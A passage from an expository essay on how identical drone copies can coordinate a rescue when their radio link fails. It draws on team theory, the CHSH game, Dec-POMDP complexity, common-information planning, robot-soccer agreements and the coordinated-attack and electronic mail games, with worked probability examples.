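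Training on self-prediction can also change the behaviour the model is learning to predict. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own tendencies, Llama's behaviour shifted about five times as much as Gemma's, and the trained Llama partly described how it had behaved before the training. A manufacturer using this method would have to train the policy before copying it to the drones, and then check its predictions against the behaviour of the trained version.

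A simpler way for a copy to find out what it would do is to run the model on the situation, as Binder and colleagues point out. If A gives its policy B's exact input in a separate session, the result should match B's action except for the effects of random draws and rounding. This also works for long answers, where the self-prediction tests failed, although it takes as much computation as making the decision. Two copies can therefore predict each other almost perfectly by running the policy, even if they are poor at answering questions about what it would do.

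Either approach can fail if the input changes slightly. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, asking about "you" instead of a capable AI agent lowered the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points, and in Aharon and colleagues' experiments, list order decided many of the choices. Saved memory can also cause failures, because each note becomes part of the input for later decisions. If B has stored a note that the mill road is flooded and A has not, A can run the right policy and still predict B incorrectly.

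## What is lost when copies see different things?

A drone that can simulate its partner perfectly still needs the partner's inputs to predict what the partner will do. When the drones see different things and can't share what they see, the best possible policy may do worse than the best policy with a communication link. In a small task, the difference can be calculated exactly.

### Two sites and one raft

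Suppose the radio is down and people at either the mill or the school need a heavy raft. The two sites are equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are just two drones and the raft needs both. Each drone's report, based on its own camera, points to the right site with probability *q*, and the drones' errors are independent.

If each drone follows its own report, there are three possible results:

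- Both reach the right site, with probability *q*².
- Both reach the wrong site, with probability (1 − *q*)².
- They split up, with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The people get their raft only if both drones reach the right site. The rescue service could instead tell both drones in advance to fly to the mill whatever they see. They would then always arrive together, but the mill would be the right site only half the time.

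With a working link, the drones could pool their reports. If the reports agree, both drones go to the reported site. If the reports conflict, the evidence cancels out and both go to the mill, which is right half the time. Their chance of success is *q*² + ½ × 2*q*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q*. Two pooled reports are therefore no more accurate than one, and the link helps only because it lets both drones act on the same information.

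At *q* = 0.9, the drones succeed with probability 0.81 if they follow their own reports, 0.50 if they use the preset site and 0.90 if they pool their reports. At *q* = 0.6, the figures are 0.36, 0.50 and 0.60, so following their own reports is the worst of the three. Following their own reports is better than using the preset site only if their cameras are accurate enough that *q*² > ½, or *q* > 0.71 approximately.

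Without a link, each drone has only four options: follow its report, do the opposite, always fly to the mill or always fly to the school. Two drones therefore have 16 combinations. As long as the reports are right at least half the time, the best combination is either for both to follow their reports or for both to fly to the same preset site. If one follows its report while the other always flies to the mill, they succeed with probability *q*/2, which is never better than if both use the preset site. A shared random seed doesn't help, because choosing among plans at random only averages their results.

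In both of the best plans, the two drones use the same rule, so being copies is no handicap here. But any two drones with the same instructions would do equally well.

Larger teams lose more when their drones receive different reports. The table shows the chance that every drone reaches the right site at *q* = 0.9. The last column gives the accuracy above which the drones do better by following their own reports than by going to a preset site.

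| Drones | Each follows its own report | Preset site | Majority of pooled reports | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.991 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.91 |

With two linked drones, a tie sends both to the mill. Each extra drone adds a report that makes the pooled answer more reliable, but without a link it is just one more drone that might go to the wrong place. Seven unlinked drones with cameras that are right 90% of the time should therefore ignore their cameras and fly to the mill.

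A drone that ignores its camera is perfectly predictable but wastes what it sees. A drone that follows its camera uses the information but becomes harder to predict. How the team should balance the two depends on the cost of splitting up. Suppose the raft could be divided, so that one drone arriving alone at the right site did half the good. Following their own reports would then earn two drones *q*² + ½ × 2*q*(1 − *q*) = *q* on average, the same as pooling, and they would lose nothing by being out of contact. (In a differing task, different observations can even help, by telling the drones apart.)

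### Choosing the rules together

*Team theory* studies this kind of problem. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed it in the 1950s to analyze organizations whose members share one goal but have different information. Marschak (1955) presented it in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a first step towards a theory of organizations in general. Radner and Marschak (1955) treated it at greater length in *Team Decision Problems*.

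In a basic team problem, the world is in some state *s* that no member sees completely. Member *i* observes *y*ᵢ, which depends on *s*, and uses a decision rule δᵢ to choose the action δᵢ(*y*ᵢ). The team receives a single payoff *u*, which depends on the state and everyone's actions. The team chooses all the rules together, in advance, to maximize the expected value of *u*(*s*, δ₁(*y*₁), …, δₙ(*y*ₙ)).

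Choosing the rules together can give a different answer from letting each member act on its own best judgement. Suppose both drones know there is an 80% chance that the mill is the right site, and each drone's report is right 85% of the time. A drone working alone should follow its report, because 85% is better than 80%. But two drones that follow their reports both reach the right site only 0.85² ≈ 72% of the time, while two that always fly to the mill succeed 80% of the time. A drone whose report points to the school should therefore fly to the mill, even though it can calculate that the school is more likely to be the right site, at about 59%.

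Checking the rules one member at a time can also leave a team with a bad plan. In the earlier example with two equally likely sites and *q* = 0.9, the team has a 0.50 chance of success if both drones always fly to the mill. If only one drone starts following its reports, the chance falls to 0.45, but if both do, it rises to 0.81. Because neither drone can improve the original plan alone, that plan is *person-by-person optimal*, the team version of a Nash equilibrium. Mahajan and Mannan (2013) warn in *Decentralized stochastic control* that such a plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint plan. With 100 equally likely sites, for example, always flying to the mill would succeed 1% of the time and remain person-by-person optimal, while following the reports would still succeed 81% of the time.

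Superrational reasoning gives copies some protection against this trap. A drone that reasons this way considers only plans that all the copies follow, so it would choose the 0.81 plan over the 0.50 plan. Designers can still fall into the trap if they adjust one drone's rule while holding the others fixed, even if they copy the final policy to the whole fleet.

Team theory also defines the value of a link as the best result with pooled information minus the best result without it. For two drones, this value is *q* − ½ when *q* is below 0.71 and *q* − *q*² above that. It peaks at about 0.21 at the break-even point and falls to zero when the reports are useless or perfect. For seven drones at *q* = 0.9, the value of a link is almost 0.50.

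### A ceiling that no intelligence removes

Better cameras would solve the two-site problem. In the *CHSH game*, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, two players can't win every time even though each player's information is already perfect. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which a referee sends each player a random bit, 0 or 1. Each player sees only their own bit and answers with a bit. To win, they must give the same answer unless both received a 1, in which case they must give different answers. The players can agree on any plan beforehand, but they can't communicate once the game starts.

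Two drones each have an independent 50% chance of seeing smoke. They must fly to different sites if both see smoke, and to the same site otherwise. A drone that sees smoke can't tell whether they should go to the same site or different ones, because that depends on what the other drone sees.

A short argument shows that no plan can handle all four cases. A plan without chance fixes four choices: where A goes with and without smoke, and where B goes with and without smoke. Suppose it works in all three cases where the drones must go to the same site:

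1. If neither sees smoke, they match, so A's no-smoke site is the same as B's no-smoke site.
2. If only B sees smoke, they match, so A's no-smoke site is the same as B's smoke site.
3. If only A sees smoke, they match, so A's smoke site is the same as B's no-smoke site.

All four choices are then the same site, so the drones also go to the same site when both see smoke, and fail. Every such plan therefore fails in at least one of four equally likely cases and succeeds at most 75% of the time. Random numbers, even shared ones, don't raise this limit because they only select among plans that each have it. *Nonlinear Bell inequality for macroscopic measurements* (2019) states this result as a theorem.

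The copies can reach the limit by both following the simplest rule. *Beware of Greeks bearing entanglement?* (2022) points out that it is optimal for both players to answer 0 every time. Likewise, two drones that always fly to the mill succeed in three cases out of four. Giving them serial numbers, different policies or far more computing power would not raise that rate, because the argument covers every possible plan.

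The limit on success can be higher. Another of Cleve and colleagues' games uses a ring with an odd number *n* of positions, like the rings in *LoopBench*. Each player learns the name of one position and answers with one of two colours. The colours must match if the two positions are the same and differ if they are adjacent. Two colours can't alternate all the way round an odd ring, so any plan fails in at least one of 2*n* equally likely cases. The best possible success rate is 5/6, or about 83%, for three positions and 21/22, or about 95%, for eleven. The players can again reach this limit by following the same rule, which numbers the positions in order around the ring and gives one colour to the even numbers and the other to the odd numbers.

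The players can beat the 75% limit if they share a pair of entangled particles. Each player uses the bit they received to choose how to measure their own particle, then answers with the outcome. The outcomes are linked in a way that no ordinary shared plan can reproduce, and the players can win with probability cos²(π/8), or about 85.4%, which is the maximum for any quantum strategy. The measurements don't carry a message, so neither player learns the other's bit.

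This is of little practical use to the drones. Someone would have to distribute the entangled particles before take-off, and each drone would have to keep its particle undisturbed until the moment of decision. Measuring a particle also uses up the entanglement, so every decision would need a new pair.

A team that faces many such decisions at once can do somewhat better than by handling each separately. In *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game*, Ambainis (2026) considers players who receive the questions for *n* games together and must win every game. If they treat each game separately, their chance of success is 0.75ⁿ. They can improve on this by linking their answers across games so that failures tend to coincide. Ambainis proves that this raises their chance to at most about 0.809ⁿ, a rate that the best plans approach as *n* grows. For ten games, the chance is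 5.6% with separate play, at most about 12% with linked answers, and about 21% with entanglement.

### Weighing the histories a partner may have

The tasks so far involve one decision. During a real flight, each drone observes, moves and observes again, and its actions affect what happens next. The Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team with a shared reward and partial views, covers such flights. For two agents it consists of:

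- a set of states of the world, such as the drones' positions and the site that needs the raft,
- a set of actions for each agent,
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions,
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the states and both actions,
- a set of observations that each agent might make,
- the probability of each pair of observations, given the states and both actions,
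- the number of steps, *T*.

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (first published in 2004), illustrate the model with two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own coordinates but can't see the other, and its moves sometimes fail, leaving it in place. Each agent's policy is its *local policy*, and the team's local policies together form a *joint policy*. Copies all have the same local policy.

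To judge an action, a drone has to consider every local history its partner might have, and what the policy would make the partner do in each case. Write *h*_A and *h*_B for the two histories and π for the shared policy. The value of action *a* to drone A is the sum, over every state *s* and every possible *h*_B, of

P(*s*, *h*_B given *h*_A) × the team's payoff in state *s* if A does *a* and B does π(*h*_B).

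Over several steps, the payoff includes the expected rewards still to come.

For the two-site task with *q* = 0.9, suppose A's report points to the mill and the policy is for each drone to follow its own report. A has four possibilities to consider:

| Right site | B's report | Probability, given A's report | Result if A flies to the mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Mill | 0.81 | Both reach the right site |
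| Mill | School | 0.09 | A arrives alone |
| School | School | 0.09 | B arrives alone |
| School | Mill | 0.01 | Both reach the wrong site |

Flying to the mill succeeds with probability 0.81. Flying to the school would succeed only if the school were the right site and B's report pointed there, which has probability 0.09.

The policy is already fixed, so A only has to apply it to each history B might have, and the calculation doesn't lead to an endless chain of simulations. However, the number of histories grows quickly. With two possible observations at each step, B has 32 possible histories after five steps and over a million after twenty.

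Finding a good policy is harder when copies see different things. An agent working alone can summarize everything it has seen as probabilities for the state of the world and plan from that summary. Mahajan and Mannan explain that this fails for a team because, from one agent's point of view, the future reward also depends on the rules the others have been following and will follow. Nobody can therefore optimize one agent's rule without specifying the rest.

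### How hard is it to find the best policy?

The simplest way to find the best policy is to try them all. Goldman and Zilberstein count about *A* to the power of *O*ᵀ local policies for an agent with *A* actions, *O* possible observations and *T* steps. With two actions and two observations, that is about 4.3 billion policies for five steps. For ten steps, the number has 309 digits.

Faster methods exist, but there is a limit to how much they can help. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is *NEXP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The worst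 cases probably take doubly exponential time, roughly as long as trying all the policies.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge square grid. The environment picks two positions at random and tells each agent one of them, bit by bit. Each agent then chooses a tile for its position. The agents avoid a penalty only if their tiles could belong to the same valid tiling. Since they don't know which positions will come up, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policy contains a valid tiling of the whole grid. If the grid has about a million positions on each side, the agents can learn their positions in 80 steps, but the policy must cover about a trillion positions.

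This result applies to copies too. When both agents receive the same position, they must choose the same tile, so in any perfect pair of policies both agents use the same tiling. A team of copies can therefore achieve the best outcome in these problems, but knowing that the policies will be identical doesn't make them easy to find.

In 2002 Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein published a fuller version. According to Goldman and Zilberstein, it showed that the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. The original paper had proved this only for three or more agents. Goldman and Zilberstein also cite 2003 work showing that approximating the best policy is just as hard in the worst case.

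Planning the mission is the hard part, since a finished policy may be quick to run. These are also worst-case results. Many real problems have a structure that makes them easier, and Goldman and Zilberstein identify several such cases. In the table, *independent* means that neither agent's actions affect how the other moves or what it observes.

| Problem | Complexity | What it means |
|---|---|---|
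| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | A computer can solve it in polynomial time |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | It needs only polynomial memory but probably more than polynomial time |
| Two or more agents that each see part of the state | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method can solve every case |
| Independent agents whose observations together reveal the state | NP-complete | A computer can check a solution in polynomial time, but finding one may take much longer |
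| The same, with one shared goal and equal costs for all moves | P-complete | A computer can solve it in polynomial time |

Independence helps because each agent can ignore its history. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that an agent in the NP-complete case can choose its best action using only its current local state and the time step. A robot on a grid of 100 squares with 20 steps then needs a table of at most 2,000 entries, instead of an entry for every route it might have taken.

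If there is also just one meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each robot takes the quickest route to it. With several possible meeting places, the planner can work out the best routes to each in advance, pick the place with the highest expected value and send both robots there. This policy is the best one as long as neither robot would ever do better by switching to another place on the way. Otherwise, a robot that has drifted far off course may serve the team best by heading for a different meeting place, even though it can't tell its partner.

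A preset rooftop is therefore easy to plan for as well as predictable. The two-site task is not one of these easy cases, because even both drones' cameras together cannot establish for certain which site needs the raft, so it is simple to solve only because it is tiny.

### A coordinator that nobody has to build

A good plan must give the drones a common basis for acting without making them ignore what only one of them has seen. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) developed the *common-information method* for finding such plans. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator doesn't know what any drone's camera shows, so instead of choosing each drone's action directly, it gives the drone a *prescription*, a rule for turning private information into an action.

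Suppose that just before the radio fails, both drones receive a bulletin about fog over the whole valley. In clear air their reports are right 90% of the time, but in fog only 60%. The coordinator sees the bulletin and chooses between two prescriptions:

- In clear air, follow your own report. The drones succeed with probability 0.81.
- In fog, fly to the mill. They succeed with probability 0.50.

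If fog and clear air are equally likely, the drones succeed 65.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% if they always followed their reports and 50% if they always flew to the mill. The shared bulletin helps even though it doesn't identify the site that needs help, because the drones can use it to decide when flying to a predictable site is better than relying on their cameras.

This works because the fog is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows about it, and so on. Suppose only A is in fog and B doesn't know it. B, in clear air, follows its own report. If A applies the fog rule and flies to the mill, they succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If A follows its poor report, they succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A should therefore act as if the air were clear, even though it knows it is in fog.

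The drones don't need a real coordinator, because its choices would depend only on information that every drone has. Each drone can carry out the same calculation and apply its own part of the result. Nayyar and colleagues proved that the real team can achieve exactly the same results as the imaginary coordinated team. Copies are well suited to this method because they run the same calculation and break ties in the same way, provided their software rounds numbers consistently. Any team could use it, though, if its members agreed on the calculation beforehand.

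The method also shortens the search. In Nayyar and colleagues' example, two agents share one observation, and each also has one private observation and chooses one action. Each observation and action has two possible values. An agent therefore has 16 possible rules, so a direct search must compare 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator compares only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the shared observation, or 32 in total. If both agents must use the same rule, as copies with no serial numbers do, the direct search has 16 options to compare and the coordinator has 8.

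For longer missions, the coordinator keeps a set of probabilities covering both the state of the world and everything the agents may have stored privately. It updates these whenever new information becomes common to all the agents. This turns the team's problem into a single-agent problem with incomplete information, to which planners can apply existing methods. But each of the coordinator's "actions" is a prescription, a whole set of rules that must cover every history a drone might have. After ten private observations with two possible values each, there are 1,024 possible histories.

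The method therefore helps most when agents share a lot or need to remember little privately. Once the drones lose their link, their common information grows only if something reaches all of them, such as the time, a change in the weather that none of them could miss, or a message, if one got through. Goldman and Zilberstein suggest that robots could agree to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't. If the drones could act only on their common information, they would go back to flying to the mill.

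A planner may also need the drones to choose between plans at random when the team must keep its average battery use, or some other quantity, below a limit. If the only aim is to deliver the raft, the best fixed plan is at least as good as any random mixture. Khan and Subramanian (2025) study teams with such limits in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*. Suppose the better of two plans uses too much power to repeat on every flight, so the drones alternate at random to stay within the limit. If each drone tossed its own coin, they would follow different plans half the time. With a shared random seed, which did not help in the two-site task, they can switch together.

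### What could a smarter copy infer?

These losses may seem to reflect a lack of intelligence, since a clever enough drone could perhaps reconstruct its partner's history and act as if the link had never failed.

How well a copy can infer what another sees depends on how closely their observations are related. Goldman and Zilberstein describe places that can hold only one robot at a time, so a robot in one of them knows that its partner isn't there. If two drones photograph the same hillside, each can infer much of the other's picture from its own. A more capable drone might also use evidence that a simpler one would miss. For example, it might work out from the wind and its map which partner is flying through smoke.

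But a drone can't infer what has left no trace in its own history. In the CHSH game, the bits are independent, so A can guess B's bit correctly only half the time. In the two-site task, the reports are partly related because both depend on which site needs help. If A's report points to the mill, B's does too with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Better reasoning can't improve on this estimate, because nothing in A's history depends on the random errors in B's camera.

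Whether a team does better with identical or independent observations depends on whether its members can communicate. If seven drones all get the same report from one satellite image, and that report is right 90% of the time, they succeed 90% of the time with or without a link. If each drone uses its own camera instead, they succeed 99.7% of the time when they can pool their reports, but only 50% of the time when they can't.

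Even if one copy correctly predicts what the other will do, the two may recover only part of the loss. In the earlier example of the flare over the mill, A could predict that B will go to the school, and so go there too. The two drones would then arrive together, but neither would reach the people who fired the flare.

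## How much can a few messages, or the sight of a partner's actions, restore?

With a working radio, the drones could share everything they see, but each drone could work out most of what the others would send. It knows its partners' policy, so it needs to hear only what it can't predict from that policy and their last messages.

### Sending only the surprises

Navigators use *dead reckoning* to estimate a position from the last known position, speed, heading and time elapsed. Drones can use it to track each other. Drone B sends drone A its position and velocity, and A estimates B's later positions by assuming that the velocity stays the same. B makes the same calculation, so it can compare A's estimate with its true position. It sends a correction only when the two differ by an agreed amount. Networked flight simulators have long used this method to save bandwidth.

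The saving depends on how the errors build up. Suppose gusts push B one step of length *s* forwards or backwards every second, with equal chance, and B sends a message when its error reaches *d*. If the error is now *x*, its square a second later will be (*x* + *s*)² or (*x* − *s*)², which average *x*² + *s*². The squared error therefore grows by *s*² per second on average, from zero just after one message to *d*² at the next, so the average gap between messages is *d*²/*s*² seconds. With a tolerance of ten steps, B sends a message every hundred seconds on average instead of every second, and with a tolerance of twenty, every four hundred.

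A steady wind that pushed B one step backwards every second would use up the ten-step tolerance in ten seconds. But B could include the wind in its message, and both drones would then allow for it in their estimates. The drones don't need to report predictable events, however large their effects. If the policy sends a drone home when its battery falls to 30%, and A knows how fast B's battery drains, B can leave without announcing it. A drone that sees a flare over the mill has to report it, because the other drone couldn't have predicted it.

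Any two machines with an agreed formula can use dead reckoning to predict each other's drift. If they also share a policy, A can predict B's decisions by running the policy on the last history B sent and the events that both of them expect. To know what A is predicting, B has to make the same calculation, leaving out everything it has seen since it sent that history. A can then take B's silence to mean that nothing surprising has happened to B, but only if the radio is reliable.

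### Plans made in the locker room

Stone and Veloso (1999), in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, studied teams that can talk freely at some times and hardly at all at others. Their example was simulated robot soccer, where a separate program controls each player and all 22 players share one radio channel. A player can act every tenth of a second but hears at most one message every fifth of a second. If the other 21 players all talked as fast as possible, it would hear one message in 42.

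Before a match, the team makes a *locker-room agreement*, and every player stores an identical copy. The agreement defines several formations and the public events that trigger a switch between them. The team starts with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. If it is losing by at least as many goals as there are minutes left, it switches to a formation with four forwards. If it is winning by at least that many, it switches to one with eight defenders. Each player keeps track of the score and the clock, so they can all switch at the same moment without sending a message.

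The agreement also includes *set-plays*, plans for situations such as corner kicks. Every player knows which plan to use from the referee's announcement. Each player then finds the assignment of players to places that requires the least total movement.

Stone and Veloso ran 38 ten-minute games against a team whose players were otherwise identical but had fixed positions and no set-plays. With set-plays alone, their team won 28 games and lost 5. With set-plays and more flexible positions, it won 34 and lost 1. These agreements, made in advance, clearly helped, but they report no games with the radio channel switched off, so we can't tell from these results how well the agreements could replace messages.

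Their tests of formation changes come closer. One player decided on a new formation and announced it once, and team-mates who heard about it passed it on. When a midfielder made the announcement, the whole team switched in 1.3 seconds on average. When the goalkeeper made it from the far end of the field, the average was 3.4 seconds and the longest delay was 23.8 seconds. A rule based on the clock avoids this delay, but it can't adapt to a situation its designers didn't foresee. In the semi-final of the 1997 RoboCup simulator competition, the team was losing to opponents who could kick the ball too hard for anyone to stop. Near the end, the rule switched the team to attack. Stone and Veloso think the 6–0 defeat might have been closer if the team had kept defending.

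A player can also miss a trigger to change formation, so every message includes the sender's current formation and the time the team adopted it. A player that receives a message with a newer formation than its own switches to it. No player waits for a message before acting. A player that wants to pass can ask a team-mate for its position, but if no answer arrives, it passes to where it estimates the team-mate to be.

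The players needed to break symmetry even to exchange messages. When one player asked the whole team for their positions, all ten teammates replied at once and only one reply got through. When each player delayed its reply by an amount that depended on its number, an average of 8.1 replies got through.

### When is a private observation worth sending?

Clocks and referees give everyone the same information. *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) presents a method for deciding when a robot should share observations that only it has made. The robots choose their actions using only what they all know, and a robot sends its private observations when they would improve the team's choice by more than the penalty for sending a message.

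*Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (Roth, 2007) explains the method with a game in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step, each agent can listen or open a door. The team gains 20 points if both agents open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door and loses 100 if they open different doors. If both listen, the team loses 2 points, and each agent hears the tiger on the left or the right. What an agent hears is correct 70% of the time, and neither agent knows what the other heard.

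The agents start by listening, and then proceed as follows:

1. Each agent lists everything the two of them might have heard. After one step, there is a 29% chance that both heard "left", a 29% chance that both heard "right" and a 21% chance of each mixed pair. The list doesn't depend on what they really heard, so both agents have the same one.
2. Each agent finds the joint action with the highest expected reward over the whole list. At this point it is to listen again.
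3. Each agent privately crosses out the possibilities that conflict with its own reports, and works out what the team should do if its partner had those reports too.
4. If the new action is better by more than the cost of a message, the agent sends all its unsent reports, and both agents update their lists.
5. When neither agent has anything more worth sending, they carry out the joint action.

An agent that has heard "left" once would still choose to listen, so it sends nothing. If it hears "left" again, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 34.2 points, compared with 32.8 for listening again, so it sends both reports. If its partner has heard "right" twice, the partner replies, the evidence cancels out, and both agents keep listening. If the partner has heard one of each, it stays silent and both agents open the right-hand door.

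Roth ran 20,000 six-step trials for each of three rules about when to send a message.

| When agents send messages | Average reward | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 7.14 | 10 |
| When the method finds it worthwhile | 5.31 | 1.77 |
| At random | −2.18 | 2.31 |

Without messages, agents using this method never open a door. With Roth's planning discount of 10% per step, they lose about 9.4 points by listening for six steps. Measured against that result, the method recovered nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of constant communication with less than a fifth of the messages. But each message contained about three reports, so the agents still sent about half as many reports as the team that communicated at every step. The comparison with silence also favors the method, because its agents ignore their own reports until they have sent them. With a better plan, silent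 agents might be able to act on what they hear.

Agents did much worse in this game when they sent messages at random, even though they sent more of them, so timing mattered. Timing did not matter in another task in Roth's thesis, in which two agents share a broadcast channel. Agents there scored 5.23 with 18 messages, 5.23 with the 7.62 messages chosen by the method, and 5.26 with 7.74 random ones.

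Agents using this method could also learn from a partner's silence. After two steps, an agent that had heard the same side twice would have sent a message, so a silent partner must have heard each side once. Copies can draw this conclusion because they all use the same rule for sending, but Roth left the interpretation of silence to future work. Agents can also save messages by considering what their partners can already see. Ioerger, in *Reasoning about Beliefs, Observability, and Information Exchange in Teamwork*, recommends sending information only when the sender is reasonably sure that the partner lacks it, so two drones with a clear view of the same flare wouldn't need to tell each other about it.

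A shared list becomes hard to maintain during a long silence. In the tiger game, it quadruples at every step and passes a million entries after ten. Roth therefore tested a version that keeps a sample of fixed size. The agents would need the same random numbers to draw the same sample, so a shared random seed would help.

A lost message would cause a worse problem, because the sender would rule out possibilities that its partner still considered, and might then open a door while the partner kept listening.

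### Why no number of receipts is enough

The *coordinated-attack problem* shows the limits of coordinating through unreliable messages. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, that general's army will be destroyed. They have no plan to attack, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn. If B receives the message, A doesn't know that, so B sends a receipt. But now B doesn't know whether the receipt has arrived, and if A sends a receipt for the receipt, A won't know whether that one has arrived.

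Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, proved that under any correct plan, whenever the generals attack, they must have common knowledge that they are attacking. As Halpern's *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains, if there is no limit on how long a message may take, its arrival can never become common knowledge. The generals therefore never attack.

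A short argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a plan never makes one general attack alone, and consider the case in which both attack after the fewest messages have arrived. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks either way. The other general must then attack even without the last message, or the sender would be alone. But then both would attack after one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest. The only remaining case is that they attack when no messages have arrived, which they had not planned to do.

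The drones can avoid the problem if they already have a plan. If the rescue service has told them all to fly to the mill at noon, and their clocks agree, they need no messages. The problem remains when a joint action depends on news that only one drone has. Even then, the proof only rules out plans that never fail, and doesn't establish how often a good plan has to fail.

### The electronic mail game with one shared payoff

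Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, reached the more discouraging result that even when many messages and receipts get through, players may behave as if none had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives a version with numbers that fit the drones.

Suppose the school is the right site for both drones 51% of the time and the mill 49% of the time, and only A can see which is right. If it is the mill, A's computer sends B a message. B's computer automatically sends a receipt, A's computer acknowledges the receipt, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a small probability ε of failing to arrive.

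Rubinstein's players have separate payoffs. Each gains *M* if both go to the right site and nothing if both go to the wrong one. If they split up, the player at the mill loses *L*, which is more than *M*, and the player at the school loses nothing. They reason as follows:

1. If A sees that the school is right, A goes to the school.
2. If B gets no message, the school is probably right, so B goes to the school.
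3. If A sends a message but gets no receipt, either the message or the receipt failed to arrive. It is slightly more likely to have been the message, because B sends a receipt only if the message arrives. B has therefore probably gone to the school, so A goes there too rather than risk losing *L*.
4. If B gets the message but no acknowledgement of its receipt, B reasons about A in the same way, and so on for any number of messages.

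Both players therefore always go to the school, even when both know that the mill is the right choice. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

This argument doesn't hold in the same way for copies that share one payoff. In the third step, A goes to the school to protect itself, even though B takes the loss if B has gone to the mill. If the drones share a payoff, the team loses *L* when they split up, whichever of them is at the mill, so A can't avoid the loss by being the one at the school.

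The drones can instead use a simple rule in which A goes to the mill whenever it sees that the mill is the right site, and B goes there whenever it receives at least one message. They fail only if the mill is the right site and the first message doesn't arrive, which has probability 0.49ε. If one message in a hundred is lost, they fail in about one mission in 200. If they always went to the school, they would go to the wrong site in 49% of missions.

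The simple rule has the higher expected payoff as long as (1 − ε)*M* > ε*L*. At a failure rate of 1%, this is true unless the loss from splitting up is at least 99 times the gain from success. Always going to the school, like always flying to the mill in the two-site task, is person-by-person optimal, so the drones or their designers will find the better rule only by comparing complete plans for the team.

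A can reduce the risk further by sending the message several times. The table shows how often the drones fail if each transmission is lost independently.

| Chance that one transmission fails | A sends the message once | A sends it three times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49% | 0.00005% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 24.5% | 6.1% |

A storm that blocks one message may block all three, so the real benefit could be smaller. The risk also never falls to zero, so certainty is impossible, as Halpern and Moses proved.

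Waiting for a receipt would not help. If A went to the mill only after receiving one, a lost receipt would leave B there alone, and a lost first message would send both drones to the school. Receipts are still useful because A can resend its message if no receipt arrives.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), developed a weaker standard than common knowledge. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. They showed that if *p* is close enough to 1, common belief can approximately replace common knowledge.

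Suppose A sends one message with a 99% chance of arriving, and B sends no receipt. If the message arrives, B knows it did and A is 99% confident that it did, so its arrival is common 0.99-belief. With automatic receipts, A's confidence falls to just under 50% if no receipt comes back. Rubinstein's chain of doubt therefore depends on the receipts. Without them, even his self-interested players could coordinate, unless *L* was extremely large.

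### Watching a partner act

A drone that can see its partner may not need a message. In the earlier two-site task, with cameras that are right 90% of the time, pooling their reports raised two drones' success rate from 81% to 90%. Suppose instead that drone 1 flies to the site its camera indicates and drone 2 watches and follows. They succeed whenever drone 1's report is right, which is also 90% of the time, so in this task seeing the partner's move works as well as having a link. The drones still need some form of symmetry breaking to settle which of them follows.

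Larger teams recover less in this way. Seven drones that follow a leader also succeed 90% of the time, but they could reach 99.7% by pooling their reports. Because the followers copy the leader, their movements reveal nothing about what their own cameras saw. Each drone could share its report by dipping a wing towards the site it favours before setting off, but every drone would have to know this code, like the conventions for hints in Hanabi.

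Copies can also learn from actions that nobody intended as signals. If A knows the shared policy π, it can use B's action *a* to update its estimate of B's local history *h*_B:

P(*h*_B given *a*) is proportional to P(*h*_B) × π(*a* given *h*_B).

Suppose drone A estimates a 2% chance that drone B has seen a crack in a dam upstream. Their shared policy always sends a drone upstream if it has seen a crack, and does so 1% of the time otherwise. If A sees B turn upstream, its estimate rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 67%. A drone with a different policy might not be able to infer anything from the turn. If the shared policy sent every drone upstream at that time anyway, A would learn nothing from the turn.

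### Traces on a wiki

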